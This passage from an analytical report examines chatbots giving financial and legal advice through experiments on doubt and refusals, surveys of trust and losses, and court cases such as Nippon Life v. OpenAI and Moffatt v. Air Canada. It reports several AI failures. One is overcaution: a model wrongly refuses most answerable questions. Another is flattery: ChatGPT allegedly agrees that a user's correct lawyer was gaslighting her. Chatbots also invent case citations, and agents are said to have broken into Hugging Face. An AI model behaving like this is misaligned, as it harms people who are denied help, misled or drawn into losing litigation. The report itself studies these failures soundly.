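The answer itself can also express doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this with 404 Americans, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For some, half of the AI answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

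| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI answer | Got the question right | Wish to use the system, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers with no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% | Not asked |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants' accuracy rose by 9 points. The gain from impersonal wording was smaller and could be due to chance. Yet people with no AI did at least as well as any group that had it, and took less time than those who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. The AI was wrong half the time, but participants who had it also did less research of their own. People without AI based 93% of their answers at least partly on their own web searches, compared with only 19%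 for those who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt.

The researchers added the doubt at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong. It seems to have improved accuracy by making people more careful in general. Participants who saw first-person doubt on some answers were right 76% of the time on those answers and 74% of the time on the rest, compared with 64% for participants who saw no doubt at all. The only wording that clearly improved accuracy also made people less keen to use the system, as the last column of the table shows.

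Doubt would be more useful if it appeared mainly on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which matching a model's wording to its internal confidence brought users' confidence closer to the model's accuracy. But in the older models that Steyvers and colleagues studied, using internal confidence to flag about two-thirds of wrong answers meant also flagging 30% of right ones. Suppose a chatbot with that ability gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. It would express doubt about 67 wrong answers and 270 right ones, so four out of five doubtful answers would be correct. Users who noticed this might start to ignore the doubt.

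A chatbot can show its confidence with a number or label instead of words, but people disagree about what it means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about designs that included a confidence score of 85%. Some took such a score to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she would not need to.

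In a survey of 1,000 American AI users for the same study, 77% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a legal matter, and 72% thought so about financial planning. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw one example of a chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Confidence labels and source labels had only small effects on what people thought of the chatbot, and those effects disappeared once people learnt whether its answer was right. A saver or tenant may not find out whether an answer was right for months, if ever, so even a small effect on their first impressions could last.

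### Declining to answer when the model does not know

Abstention means that a model says it does not know, or declines to answer, instead of guessing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models fail to abstain when they should. Its measure, which it calls the hallucination rate, works like this:

Guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

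The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These percentages leave out every question the model got right, so they are not error rates. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 50 and declines 50, a guessing rate of 50%. Another answers 400 correctly, guesses wrongly on 66 and declines 534, a guessing rate of 11%. The second model has a much lower guessing rate, but it gives more wrong answers and far fewer correct ones. The numbers of correct answers are invented, and the example does not compare the models named above.

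A model can also decline questions that it could have answered. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable questions.

Nahar and colleagues also tested how people react to refusals. They showed 599 Americans 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were right and some were wrong, and most participants also saw some refusals. People rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They preferred right answers to wrong ones by about 0.75 points, but they preferred either kind of answer to a refusal by nearly two points, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate.

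Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare. When the chatbot declined two of the 18 questions, a short explanation, such as saying it had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it declined four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Refusing some questions did not make people think the chatbot's other answers were more accurate than those of a chatbot that never refused.

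Participants had not asked the questions themselves and lost nothing if an answer was wrong, so a person with a real claim might value caution more. But if developers use ratings like these in training, they further reward models for guessing.

### Refusing licensed advice and referring people on

A provider can also refuse a whole class of questions, whether or not the model can answer them correctly. Many people thought OpenAI had done this in autumn 2025. By 3 October, OpenAI's *Usage policies* barred people from using its services to give personalised legal, medical or other advice that requires a licence, unless a suitably licensed person was appropriately involved. The clause doesn't name financial advice, but it is broad enough to cover it wherever a licence is needed. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* describes how users on X took the policy to mean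 that ChatGPT would stop answering legal and medical questions.

The policy changed little for someone typing in a question. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's briefing, explains that people could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice, and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* likewise describes the clause as a way of shifting responsibility to users. In a later study by Escher and colleagues, an attorney criticised the advice that AI models gave to homeowners facing foreclosure. OpenAI released one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, after the policy, so the policy had not stopped it from answering such questions.

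An actual refusal would do the most harm to people who cannot pay a professional, because they may lose the only help they were going to get. Someone who has a solicitor loses only a few minutes. Referring people elsewhere doesn't solve this if no service can take them. Legal aid organisations in the US, for example, already turn away many eligible applicants.

It makes more sense for a chatbot to refuse to advise a migrant who risks deportation than a tenant who risks losing a £70 court fee, but a blanket rule would treat them alike. Many replies in Escher's tests gave advice and also suggested a lawyer or other expert help. Users still get help this way, but those who can't afford a lawyer have only the chatbot's advice, which may be wrong.

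### Asking first, or bringing in a person

Many errors arise because the user left out something important, and links and disclaimers don't fix that. In a medical study that Blanchard and colleagues review, leading models did well when researchers gave them cases directly. Laypeople using the same models did worse than the models alone, and no better than people relying on their usual resources. The problem was therefore probably in what people told the models or how they used the replies.

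A model that asked for missing facts before it answered might close part of that gap. In the *AI Financial Advice* simulation, fuller financial details improved the advice on spending but did not correct every fault. Answering questions also takes the user's time, and the questions help only if the model identifies what is missing. In the *LexPilot* experiment, advanced models seldom pointed out missing facts.

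Handing doubtful questions to a human adviser would catch more errors but cost much more. The chatbot that expressed doubt about 337 of its 1,000 answers was wrong in 67 of those. If a person answered those 337 questions without mistakes, the chatbot would answer the other 663 and get 33 wrong, so its error rate would fall from 10% to 5%. At a hypothetical £20 per consultation, this would cost £6,740, or about £100 for each error caught. That is poor value for a question about savings rates, but good value for a pension decision like the one that cost the saver in the earlier example about £6,560. A provider would therefore do better to choose which questions to hand over by the size of the possible loss as well as by the chatbot's expressed doubt.

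## Surveys of use, trust and reported losses

Surveys can reach people who have asked chatbots about their own money and legal problems, whereas most experiments use invented problems. Surveys show that many users believe in protections that don't exist, but provide much weaker evidence about losses. Published figures for the share of adults reporting losses range from about 2% in the UK to 19% in the US, and the 19% may come from a misreported percentage.

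### Who asks, and about what

About 16% of UK consumers use AI for at least one personal finance task, according to the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*. The FCA commissioned the survey for the Mills review, and the research firm Yonder ran it online between 21 and 29 April 2026, questioning 5,026 adults with an everyday bank account. Nearly half of the small group looking for debt advice had used AI to help, as had around a third of those choosing pensions or investments. Among the 769 people who used AI for money tasks, 61% had asked it to suggest what they should do based on information they gave it, which is closer to advice than to guidance.

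In a July 2026 survey of 2,000 UK adults by the polling firm Opinium, 15% had asked a chatbot for financial advice and 8% for legal advice. The comparison site Uswitch paid for the survey and published it as *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026).

Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* reports a Yonder survey of 4,189 adults from 10 to 14 September 2025, about half of whom used AI to search the web. Of those AI users, 17% said they often or always used the results as a substitute for a financial professional's advice, and 13% for a legal professional's, or about 9% and 7% of all adults surveyed. Many of them might never have paid for a professional, since few people do. But money management and drafting text were the only purposes for which users relied more on AI than on an ordinary search engine when making decisions.

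In a US Gallup poll in spring 2026, about one in five people who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI, and about a third had gone to a professional adviser (Fortune, 2026).

### Trust depends on the question

According to Mills, around 26% of UK consumers trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice. But the survey question was about how far tools like ChatGPT provide reliable financial "information or advice". Someone who thinks ChatGPT explains ISAs well but wouldn't trust it to choose one could still call it reliable, so the 26% may overstate trust in advice itself.

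Two other surveys seem to show much more trust. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* used the online platform Attest on 24 July 2026 to survey 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults for the Oxford Internet Institute in December 2025.

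| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, April 2026 | 5,026 UK bank customers | Whether AI tools provide reliable financial information or advice | 26% reliable, 36% unreliable |
| FCA, July 2026 | 666 actual or potential investors aged 18 to 40 | Trust in AI tools | 56% trust them |
| Which?, September 2025 | 2,092 users of AI search | Trust in the results | 47% to a reasonable or great extent |
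| Enock and Margetts, December 2025 | About a third of 2,002 UK adults | Trust in the accuracy of chatbots' information on legal matters | 69% at least somewhat |
| Gallup, spring 2026 | US adults aged 21 and over | Confidence in AI's expertise for managing money | About 30% have some or a great deal |

Much of the spread comes from surveys counting different levels of trust. Enock and Margetts found that 69% of respondents trusted chatbots on legal matters at least somewhat, but only 18.7% trusted them very much. In the FCA's April survey, 19% trusted AI tools completely or a lot to provide accurate information, and 76% trusted them at least a little. In both surveys, about one respondent in five reported strong trust.

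The surveys also sampled different people. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and 92.7% of their sample had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. They warn that their participants are probably more comfortable with technology than the public, which may also have raised the trust figures. Even so, participants trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots on legal matters.

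The surveys' findings on age appear to conflict. In the FCA's April survey, 37% of people aged 25 to 34 considered AI tools reliable for financial information or advice, compared with 12% of those aged 75 and over. Enock and Margetts found that, after adjusting for whether people use chatbots regularly, the odds of trusting them on legal matters rose by 12% to 14% with each extra decade of age. The FCA's percentages are not adjusted in this way. Older people use chatbots less, and people who seldom use them trust them less. An older person who uses one regularly may therefore trust its legal answers at least as much as a younger user would.

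### Beliefs about protection

Yonder asked people to imagine getting advice about investment options from a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, then asked what they could do if something went wrong. The correct answer was "none of these". Two incorrect options were that they could take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and that they had a right to have the firm consider the complaint fairly and decide how to put things right.

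| Answer | All consumers | People who have used AI | People who use AI for personal finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these (correct) | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| One or both wrong options | 21% | 24% | 41% |
| Don't know | 39% | 33% | 20% |

People who used AI for their finances were about as likely as anyone else to answer correctly, but fewer of them said they didn't know and more believed in a protection that doesn't exist. Believing in the protection may make people more willing to use AI, or familiarity with AI may make them overconfident. The 40% figure may overstate how many people knew the right answer, since someone who expected to sue the chatbot's maker would also have had to choose "none of these".

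Regular AI users who trusted the tools to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them were also more likely to think, wrongly, that there was a route to complain (39%, compared with 18% of those who did not). Mills also reports that many participants in eight focus groups, held in London and Leeds in March 2026, assumed that safeguards were already in place.

Younger investors had similar misconceptions. In the FCA's July survey, 44% thought that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation from the FSCS or the ombudsman if AI advice went wrong. Some may have been thinking of specialised advice tools, which the FCA says are likely to fall within its remit. The survey also found that 38% believed it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output, though the figure does not show how many had done so. Since 86% understood the need to check AI's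 sources, at least 24% held both views.

A January 2025 survey suggests that whether people expect compensation for losses caused by AI errors depends on the kind of loss. *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025) reports the results from 4,000 UK adults, questioned online for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators work together. One group imagined that an AI tool had miscalculated the tax on a pension withdrawal, leading to a penalty from HMRC. Of this group, 41% expected no compensation, while 27% thought HMRC would let them correct the error without a penalty because AI had caused it. Another group imagined losing money on an investment after AI advice, and 53% expected no compensation.

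### What people do with the answer

In the FCA's April survey of 630 people who had used AI while choosing financial products, most said they had compared the AI's advice with other information. The share was 72% to 80% for savings accounts, home and car insurance, current accounts and investments, and 62% for credit cards. Depending on the product, 14% to 25% said they had followed the AI's suggestion. The share who acted on the advice could be higher, because although people could give more than one answer, someone who compared several sources and then followed the suggestion might have mentioned only the comparison.

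In the Uswitch survey, 18% of all adults said they had acted on personal advice from a chatbot without checking it with anyone else. Some of them may have checked a website, which the question did not cover. People may also overestimate how often they check. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link, though they were only answering trivia questions.

### Losses that people report

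The most widely repeated loss figure comes from Pearl.com, which sells AI answers checked by human experts and so benefits if people distrust unchecked ones. According to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025), 20% of people in Pearl's survey had acted on financial advice from AI, and 19% reported losing $100 or more by doing so. For Gen Z, the youngest adults, the figure was 27%.

Those two percentages are hard to reconcile. Pearl surveyed 2,000 US adults. If both figures are shares of the whole sample, about 400 people acted on AI advice and 380 of them lost at least $100. If the 19% applies only to those who acted, about 76 people lost money, which is less than 4% of the sample. Press reports have used both versions. The headline of *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost* (Kessel, 2025) applies the figure to people who took the advice, but the summary beneath it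 refers to 19% of Americans. Pearl also let respondents decide what counted as bad advice and did not ask how they had lost the money, so the poll is poor evidence for any national loss rate.

Uswitch published its wording and sample sizes, which makes its figure easier to assess. It asked 837 people who had used AI for advice whether a chatbot had ever given them advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem". 23% said yes, and a quarter of that group reported a financial loss. Uswitch scales this up to about 1.3 million people, but the estimate is based on roughly 48 respondents. If the 2,000 adults surveyed were a random sample, the true number could plausibly be between 0.9 million and 1.7 million. The losses did not necessarily come from advice on money or law, because the survey also covered travel, health and careers.

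In the earlier DRCF survey, 11% of people who had noticed problems with AI output said the problems had harmed them or someone else. That is between 4% and 8% of all AI users. The figure is a range because the report is inconsistent about how many had noticed a problem. Harm included offensive replies and getting caught using AI in university work, so the share who lost money must be smaller. Only 6% had ever sought redress, which could mean compensation, an apology or a change to the tool. Of the rest, 12% said they had needed redress but did not know how to get it, and 10% said they had needed it but thought it impossible to get. Complaint records would therefore miss many people who felt they had a grievance.

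Surveys of accountants provide second-hand evidence that businesses have lost money on AI advice. Dext, which sells bookkeeping software, surveyed 500 UK accountants and bookkeepers for *UK businesses losing money to ChatGPT-style tax and financial advice, accountants warn* (2025), published on 18 December 2025. Half said they knew of businesses that had suffered such losses. Six months later, Dext's *Australian businesses losing money to ChatGPT-style tax and financial advice, accountants warn* (2026) reported that 63% of 500 Australian accountants and bookkeepers said the same.

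An accountant needs to know of only one such business to say yes. If, for illustration, each accountant had 70 clients and 1% of businesses lost money this way, about half of accountants would have at least one affected client (1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.5). Dext's result is therefore compatible with a low rate of loss. Several accountants may also have heard about the same business, and the survey doesn't measure losses to consumers.

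### Why self-reports can be too high or too low

People can blame a chatbot for a loss it did not cause. A saver might put £5,000 into a diversified fund on a chatbot's suggestion, see the market fall by 10% and report a £500 loss. If they would otherwise have bought a similar fund, the advice cost them nothing. A loss rate for AI also means little without one for the alternatives, because people regret decisions that had nothing to do with AI. *Financial Experts Urge Caution* (Gibson, 2025) reports a survey in which 57% of Americans regretted financial decisions they had made after trusting online guidance. The survey's sponsor, the CFP Board, certifies human financial planners, so it may have an interest in the result.

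Surveys miss other losses, such as insurance claims that people wrongly decide not to make, because nobody discovers them. A saver who earns £300 in an expensive fund, but would have earned £400 in a cheap one, is £100 worse off. The saver will probably still call the advice a success because the fund made a profit.

These errors do not reliably cancel out. Suppose that 40 people in a sample of 2,000 lost money because of a chatbot, but only 16 of them know it and report it. If 2% of the remaining 1,960 wrongly blame a chatbot for a loss, they add about 39 reports. The survey would count 55 losses, not far from the true 40, but 39 of those reports would be mistaken and 24 of the real losses would be missing.

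### Gains as well as losses

Neither Uswitch nor Pearl published a count of people who had gained money from AI advice. Intuit, a finance software company that builds AI into its own products, asked about both benefits and mistakes when it surveyed more than 1,000 people in the US through its Credit Karma business. Fortune's *80% of millennials and Gen Z who used AI for financial advice* (2025) reports that 80% of those who had followed the advice thought it had helped their finances. But more than half of those who had used AI for financial advice said it had led them to make a poor decision or a mistake.

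Anyone who made a mistake because of the advice had presumably followed it, so at least 30% of followers reported both a benefit and a mistake. A person might have followed a chatbot's advice to pay off a credit card sooner and also to buy a fund they later regretted. The published percentages do not include amounts, so they cannot show whether that person gained or lost money overall.

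## Court cases and other documented incidents

Court files occasionally show what someone asked a chatbot, what it replied and how a loss followed, which surveys seldom record. The most detailed example so far is a lawsuit that Nippon Life Insurance Company of America filed against OpenAI on 4 March 2026 in the US federal court for the Northern District of Illinois. The account comes mainly from the insurer's complaint, and no court has yet tested its allegations about ChatGPT.

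### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, a freight company that bought group disability insurance from Nippon Life. (Some press reports wrongly call her a former employee of the insurer.) In 2019 she claimed long-term disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon Life approved the claim but stopped paying in November 2021 because it decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued in December 2022, and they settled on 2 January 2024. Nippon Life paid her a sum it did not disclose in its complaint, and she gave up all claims connected with the policy. The court then dismissed her case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

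According to Nippon Life (2026), she wrote to her lawyer a year later, on 3 January 2025, that the settlement might rest on errors or missing documents. He replied four days later that it did not, and that nobody could reopen the case because she had signed a release. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. After ChatGPT allegedly told her that he was, and that he had invalidated her feelings and deflected responsibility, she fired her lawyers.

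She then described the settlement to ChatGPT and asked how to undo it. It allegedly drafted a motion under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court set aside a final judgment in limited circumstances. In it, she argued that her former lawyer had pressed her into signing a blank signature page, and that she had received the full agreement late and found terms she had not known about. A lawyer would also have started from Rule 60(b), but the motion based the complaint about her lawyer on Rule 60(b)(3), which covers misconduct by the opposing party. The judge denied the motion on 13 February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

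By then she had filed a second lawsuit, against the companies Davies Life & Health and Allsup, and in March she added Nippon Life as a defendant. The insurer lists 30 papers she filed in the first case after her motion to reopen it, and 57 in the second, not counting her complaints. It says ChatGPT drafted or helped draft all of them, and that it has spent about $300,000 on the litigation, or roughly $3,400 per paper.

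One of those papers cited a 2013 federal decision, *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, which does not exist. When the insurer's side asked ChatGPT whether it knew the case, the answer was yes, with the same volume and page number. Bayles (2026), in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, points to a real case of that name, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2011. That case also concerned whether Gateway, a computer company, could force a dispute into arbitration, but it was about consumer protection, not employee benefits. Anyone who searched only for the name would have found the real case and might not have checked further.

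The insurer bases its inference that ChatGPT wrote the papers partly on their style, including a "scales of justice" symbol in the headings. Bayles could not establish whether the insurer had obtained Dela Torre's chat history, so the exchange about gaslighting remains a specific but unconfirmed allegation.

### Three claims and OpenAI's reply

Nippon Life claims that OpenAI interfered with a contract by inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement. To win on this claim, the insurer must show that OpenAI knew about the agreement and intentionally caused the breach. Nippon Life also claims that OpenAI aided an abuse of process, alleging that Dela Torre used court procedures to punish the insurer and that ChatGPT made this possible. Its third claim is that OpenAI practised law without a licence. Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and orders barring OpenAI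 from giving Dela Torre legal help or practising law in Illinois.

On 15 May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that the company argued ChatGPT is not a person and uses no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also said that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself with the help of a tool, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. It argued that the judge in her own cases was the right person to decide whether her arguments were proper.

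Much of the dispute is about knowledge and intent. OpenAI says that software that predicts the next words in a text can't have either. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes the insurer's answer that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. OpenAI trained the model, and the insurer alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon Life has also cited OpenAI's own account of how its AI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, which described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. That wording is awkward for a company that calls its product a text predictor, but it is weak evidence about an ordinary chat with a different model eighteen months earlier.

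A hearing was due on 30 June, according to the Miami Herald's *All rise! ChatGPT stands accused of practicing law without a license*. The case was still pending on 9 October, when Kalish wrote about it, and there is no reported ruling on the motion. A ruling for the insurer at this stage would establish only that its allegations, if true, could support a claim.

### What the user lost

The National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) notes that Nippon Life did not sue Dela Torre. The AI Incident Database's *Graciela Dela Torre* page lists her as someone harmed in the incident, but the harm is hard to quantify. ChatGPT's advice cannot have caused her to lose the disability claim, because she had already exchanged it for the settlement. Nothing in the complaint suggests that she had to return the money or pay a fine. She did lose more than a year of effort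 and the lawyers who had negotiated the settlement.

She may also have lost a valid claim in the second lawsuit, which included claims against Davies and Allsup. One claim was that someone had interfered with her Social Security disability benefits. The settlement released only Nippon Life. If any of the other claims had merit, dozens of poor filings could have obscured it. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026), a commentary by two lawyers, describes Nippon Life as having successfully defended both suits but does not explain what happened to the claims against the other companies.

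Dela Torre did not respond to Bayles's request for comment. She evidently did not see herself as ChatGPT's victim the previous September, when she described it in a court filing as "a tool specifically designed to help individuals like me" and objected that the insurer wanted her login details.

Her case is unusual because, if the insurer is right, a chatbot persuaded her to discard a lawyer's correct advice. Most arguments for chatbots as a source of legal help assume that the user would otherwise have nobody to ask. Her question also invited agreement. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation told Bayles that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people they can't do what they want, and said that AI can't grapple with those limits.

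The largest measurable cost, the $300,000, fell on the opposing insurer. Estimates that count only users' own losses leave out such costs, which other companies face too. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), lawyers describe a wave of suits against companies that collect mortgage payments. The suits are brought by people without lawyers and are full of invented citations and long-discredited arguments.

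### Invented citations

Far more has been documented about self-represented litigants (people who go to court without a lawyer) citing cases that an AI tool made up. Lawyers have done this too. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that made the problem widely known, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used count of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put it at 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them from 2025. By 17 November 2026 it had passed 2,000, most of them involving people who represented themselves, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives a US total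 of 1,058 at the start of June, about 60% from self-represented litigants and 40% from lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate UK list, which includes both suspected and confirmed cases. It reached 100 in October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. The totals count decisions, so the same litigant can appear more than once. Some of the growth may also come from judges and opponents who now know to check for invented material.

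The database entries record how the court responded. In the late January 2026 version, the 50 most recent decisions covered two weeks, and 30 of them involved self-represented litigants.

| What the court did | Self-represented litigants, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Gave a warning (and in one case struck out arguments) | 15 |
| Imposed no penalty that the database lists | 7 |
| Ordered the litigant to correct, explain or document the filing, or refused to consider it | 5 |
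| Ordered the litigant to pay money | 2 |
| Recommended dismissing the case permanently | 1 |

One of the two payments was $500, and the database gives no amount for the other. Some courts have imposed larger penalties. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) reports that a Missouri appeal court made a self-represented litigant pay $10,000 for a frivolous appeal that contained invented cases, and that a federal court in Michigan fined another such litigant $2,900. *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a federal judge in Ohio ordered a man who was suing over disability insurance to pay $1,500, dismissed his case and restricted his future filings. The judge's reasons included his repeated failure to appear as well as his invented citations. The dismissal was without prejudice, so in principle he could sue again.

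It is harder to say how often an invented citation makes someone lose a claim that they would otherwise have won. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists *Williams v. Capital One Bank* (2025), in which a judge warned a self-represented plaintiff about invented cases and dismissed the action with prejudice, though the invented cases were not necessarily the reason for the dismissal. In a Michigan case from January 2026, the judge refused to read a "Legal Analysis Report" that a plaintiff had produced with ChatGPT-4o, then denied her motion. Her motion, like Dela Torre's, was under Rule 60(b), and such motions often fail even when no chatbot is involved.

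Other courts were lenient about such errors. A Texas appeal court could find almost none of the cases cited in one litigant's supplementary brief, but considered the merits of the appeal anyway. The federal appeal court in Chicago suspected that a self-represented plaintiff had used AI, reminded him that "accuracy and honesty matter", and sent his case back to the lower court without penalizing him.

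Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted in Willison (2025), calls it a scandal that free or cheap AI tools have "betrayed" so many people who cannot afford a lawyer and damaged their cases. The January decisions suggest that the formal penalty is usually mild, but they don't measure the damage to a litigant's credibility or the weeks spent on an argument that no court could accept.

These entries also contain little about the earlier steps. Only two of the 30 name the chatbot, which was ChatGPT both times. In most of the rest, the judge inferred from the invented citations that the litigant had used AI. Hardly any record what the litigant asked or whether the chatbot advised them to check. The database is therefore good evidence that people file wrong answers in court, but it offers little evidence of why they believed them.

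### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In a small Canadian case from 2024, it was clear how a chatbot's wrong answer had led to a customer's loss, and the customer won. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a reduced bereavement fare. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its reply linked to a page with the real rule, under which the airline gave no such refunds for completed trips. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied in time, but Air Canada turned him down.

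He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it thought treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It reasoned that a chatbot is part of a company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page of a website against another.

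The tribunal found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline had a duty to take reasonable care that what it told its customer was accurate, failed to take that care, and caused him a loss when he reasonably relied on the answer. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Moffatt's case was easy to prove, partly because he had kept a screenshot, so nobody could dispute what the chatbot had said. His loss was the difference between two fares. The airline also had a contract with him and knew its own refund policy, so it was well placed to prevent the error. Someone who gets the same wrong answer from ChatGPT may have a screenshot and the same loss, but OpenAI didn't sell them the ticket and doesn't set the refund policy.

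The ruling does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. It is also not strictly a case about the current kind of chatbot. Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot in the month that OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the airline did not tell the tribunal how it worked. The principle should apply even more easily to a bank or insurer that chooses to put a modern model on its website, knowing that such models make mistakes.

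Moffatt's failure to open the link was also typical. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment on links and explanations never opened a link. An airline that could use the link as a defence would have little reason to correct the answer above it.

### Tax, pensions and insurance

There appears to be no published court or ombudsman decision finding that a general-purpose chatbot's wrong answer cost a consumer a stated sum in tax, pension savings or insurance. The closest cases involve financial disputes, but the chatbot was usually first used late in the dispute.

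In *Huish v HMRC*, a tax appeal that a UK tribunal decided in January 2026, a self-represented taxpayer cited four invented cases. Charlotin lists no penalty. A Pennsylvania case against Navy Federal Credit Union involved two invented citations. In an Arizona case against the lender TitleMax, the judge refused to let the plaintiff amend his claim because the amendment would have been futile. In all three cases, the two sides were already in dispute before the litigant wrote the filing. A chatbot may have encouraged these people to pursue weak claims or spoilt good ones, but the entries do not suggest that it caused the original financial disputes.

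This differs from the losses that the answer tests point to. Saturn's £17,500 pension charge, for instance, would arise because a saver acted on a wrong figure before any dispute began. To prove such a loss, the saver would need a copy of the conversation, evidence that they would have paid in less without it, and someone to hold responsible. HMRC could impose the charge without asking where the figure came from.

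Complaints data would not fill the gap in the UK. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the Financial Ombudsman Service's remit, so a low number of complaints about them does not show how often their advice is wrong. The data should be more informative about banks' and insurers' own chatbots, but customers may complain about a refused claim or an unexpected fee without mentioning that a chatbot first gave them the wrong answer.

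### What never reaches a court

Court records cover only the disputes that people file. They leave out the householder whom a chatbot put off making a valid insurance claim, the tenant who relied on a wrong deadline and gave up, and the worker who accepted a poor offer because a chatbot had told them the law was against them. Wrong advice is therefore easier to document when it leads people to file too much, which helps explain why the best-documented case involves someone who filed dozens of papers against a company that could afford to investigate them.

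The kinds of error on record are skewed in the same way. Of the 50 decisions in the January version of the database, 47 involved an invented case, rule or other material, and two involved a case that a later court had overturned. But the chatbots that Curran and colleagues tested rarely invented laws and often misdescribed real ones. Some of the difference arises because the database concentrates on inventions by design. The rest is probably because inventions are easier to catch, while a real statute applied to the wrong kind of tenancy looks like an ordinary bad argument that a lawyer might make.

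Courts miss some invented citations too. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the judge gave a warning without determining whether the plaintiff's brief contained any. Charlotin ran the brief through a citation checker he built, which found at least two. He offers demonstrations of the checker to interested readers, so he has a stake in showing what judges overlook, but anyone can check his findings by looking up the citations.

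Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain no serious error, but the number may be large. Kalish cites two studies in which software flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by self-represented litigants. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in California's Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026. These signs don't prove that AI was used, but if the real share is anywhere near these figures, most people who use a chatbot to write to a court probably never appear in the database. Some of them will have won claims that they could not have written on their own, but nobody counts these cases.

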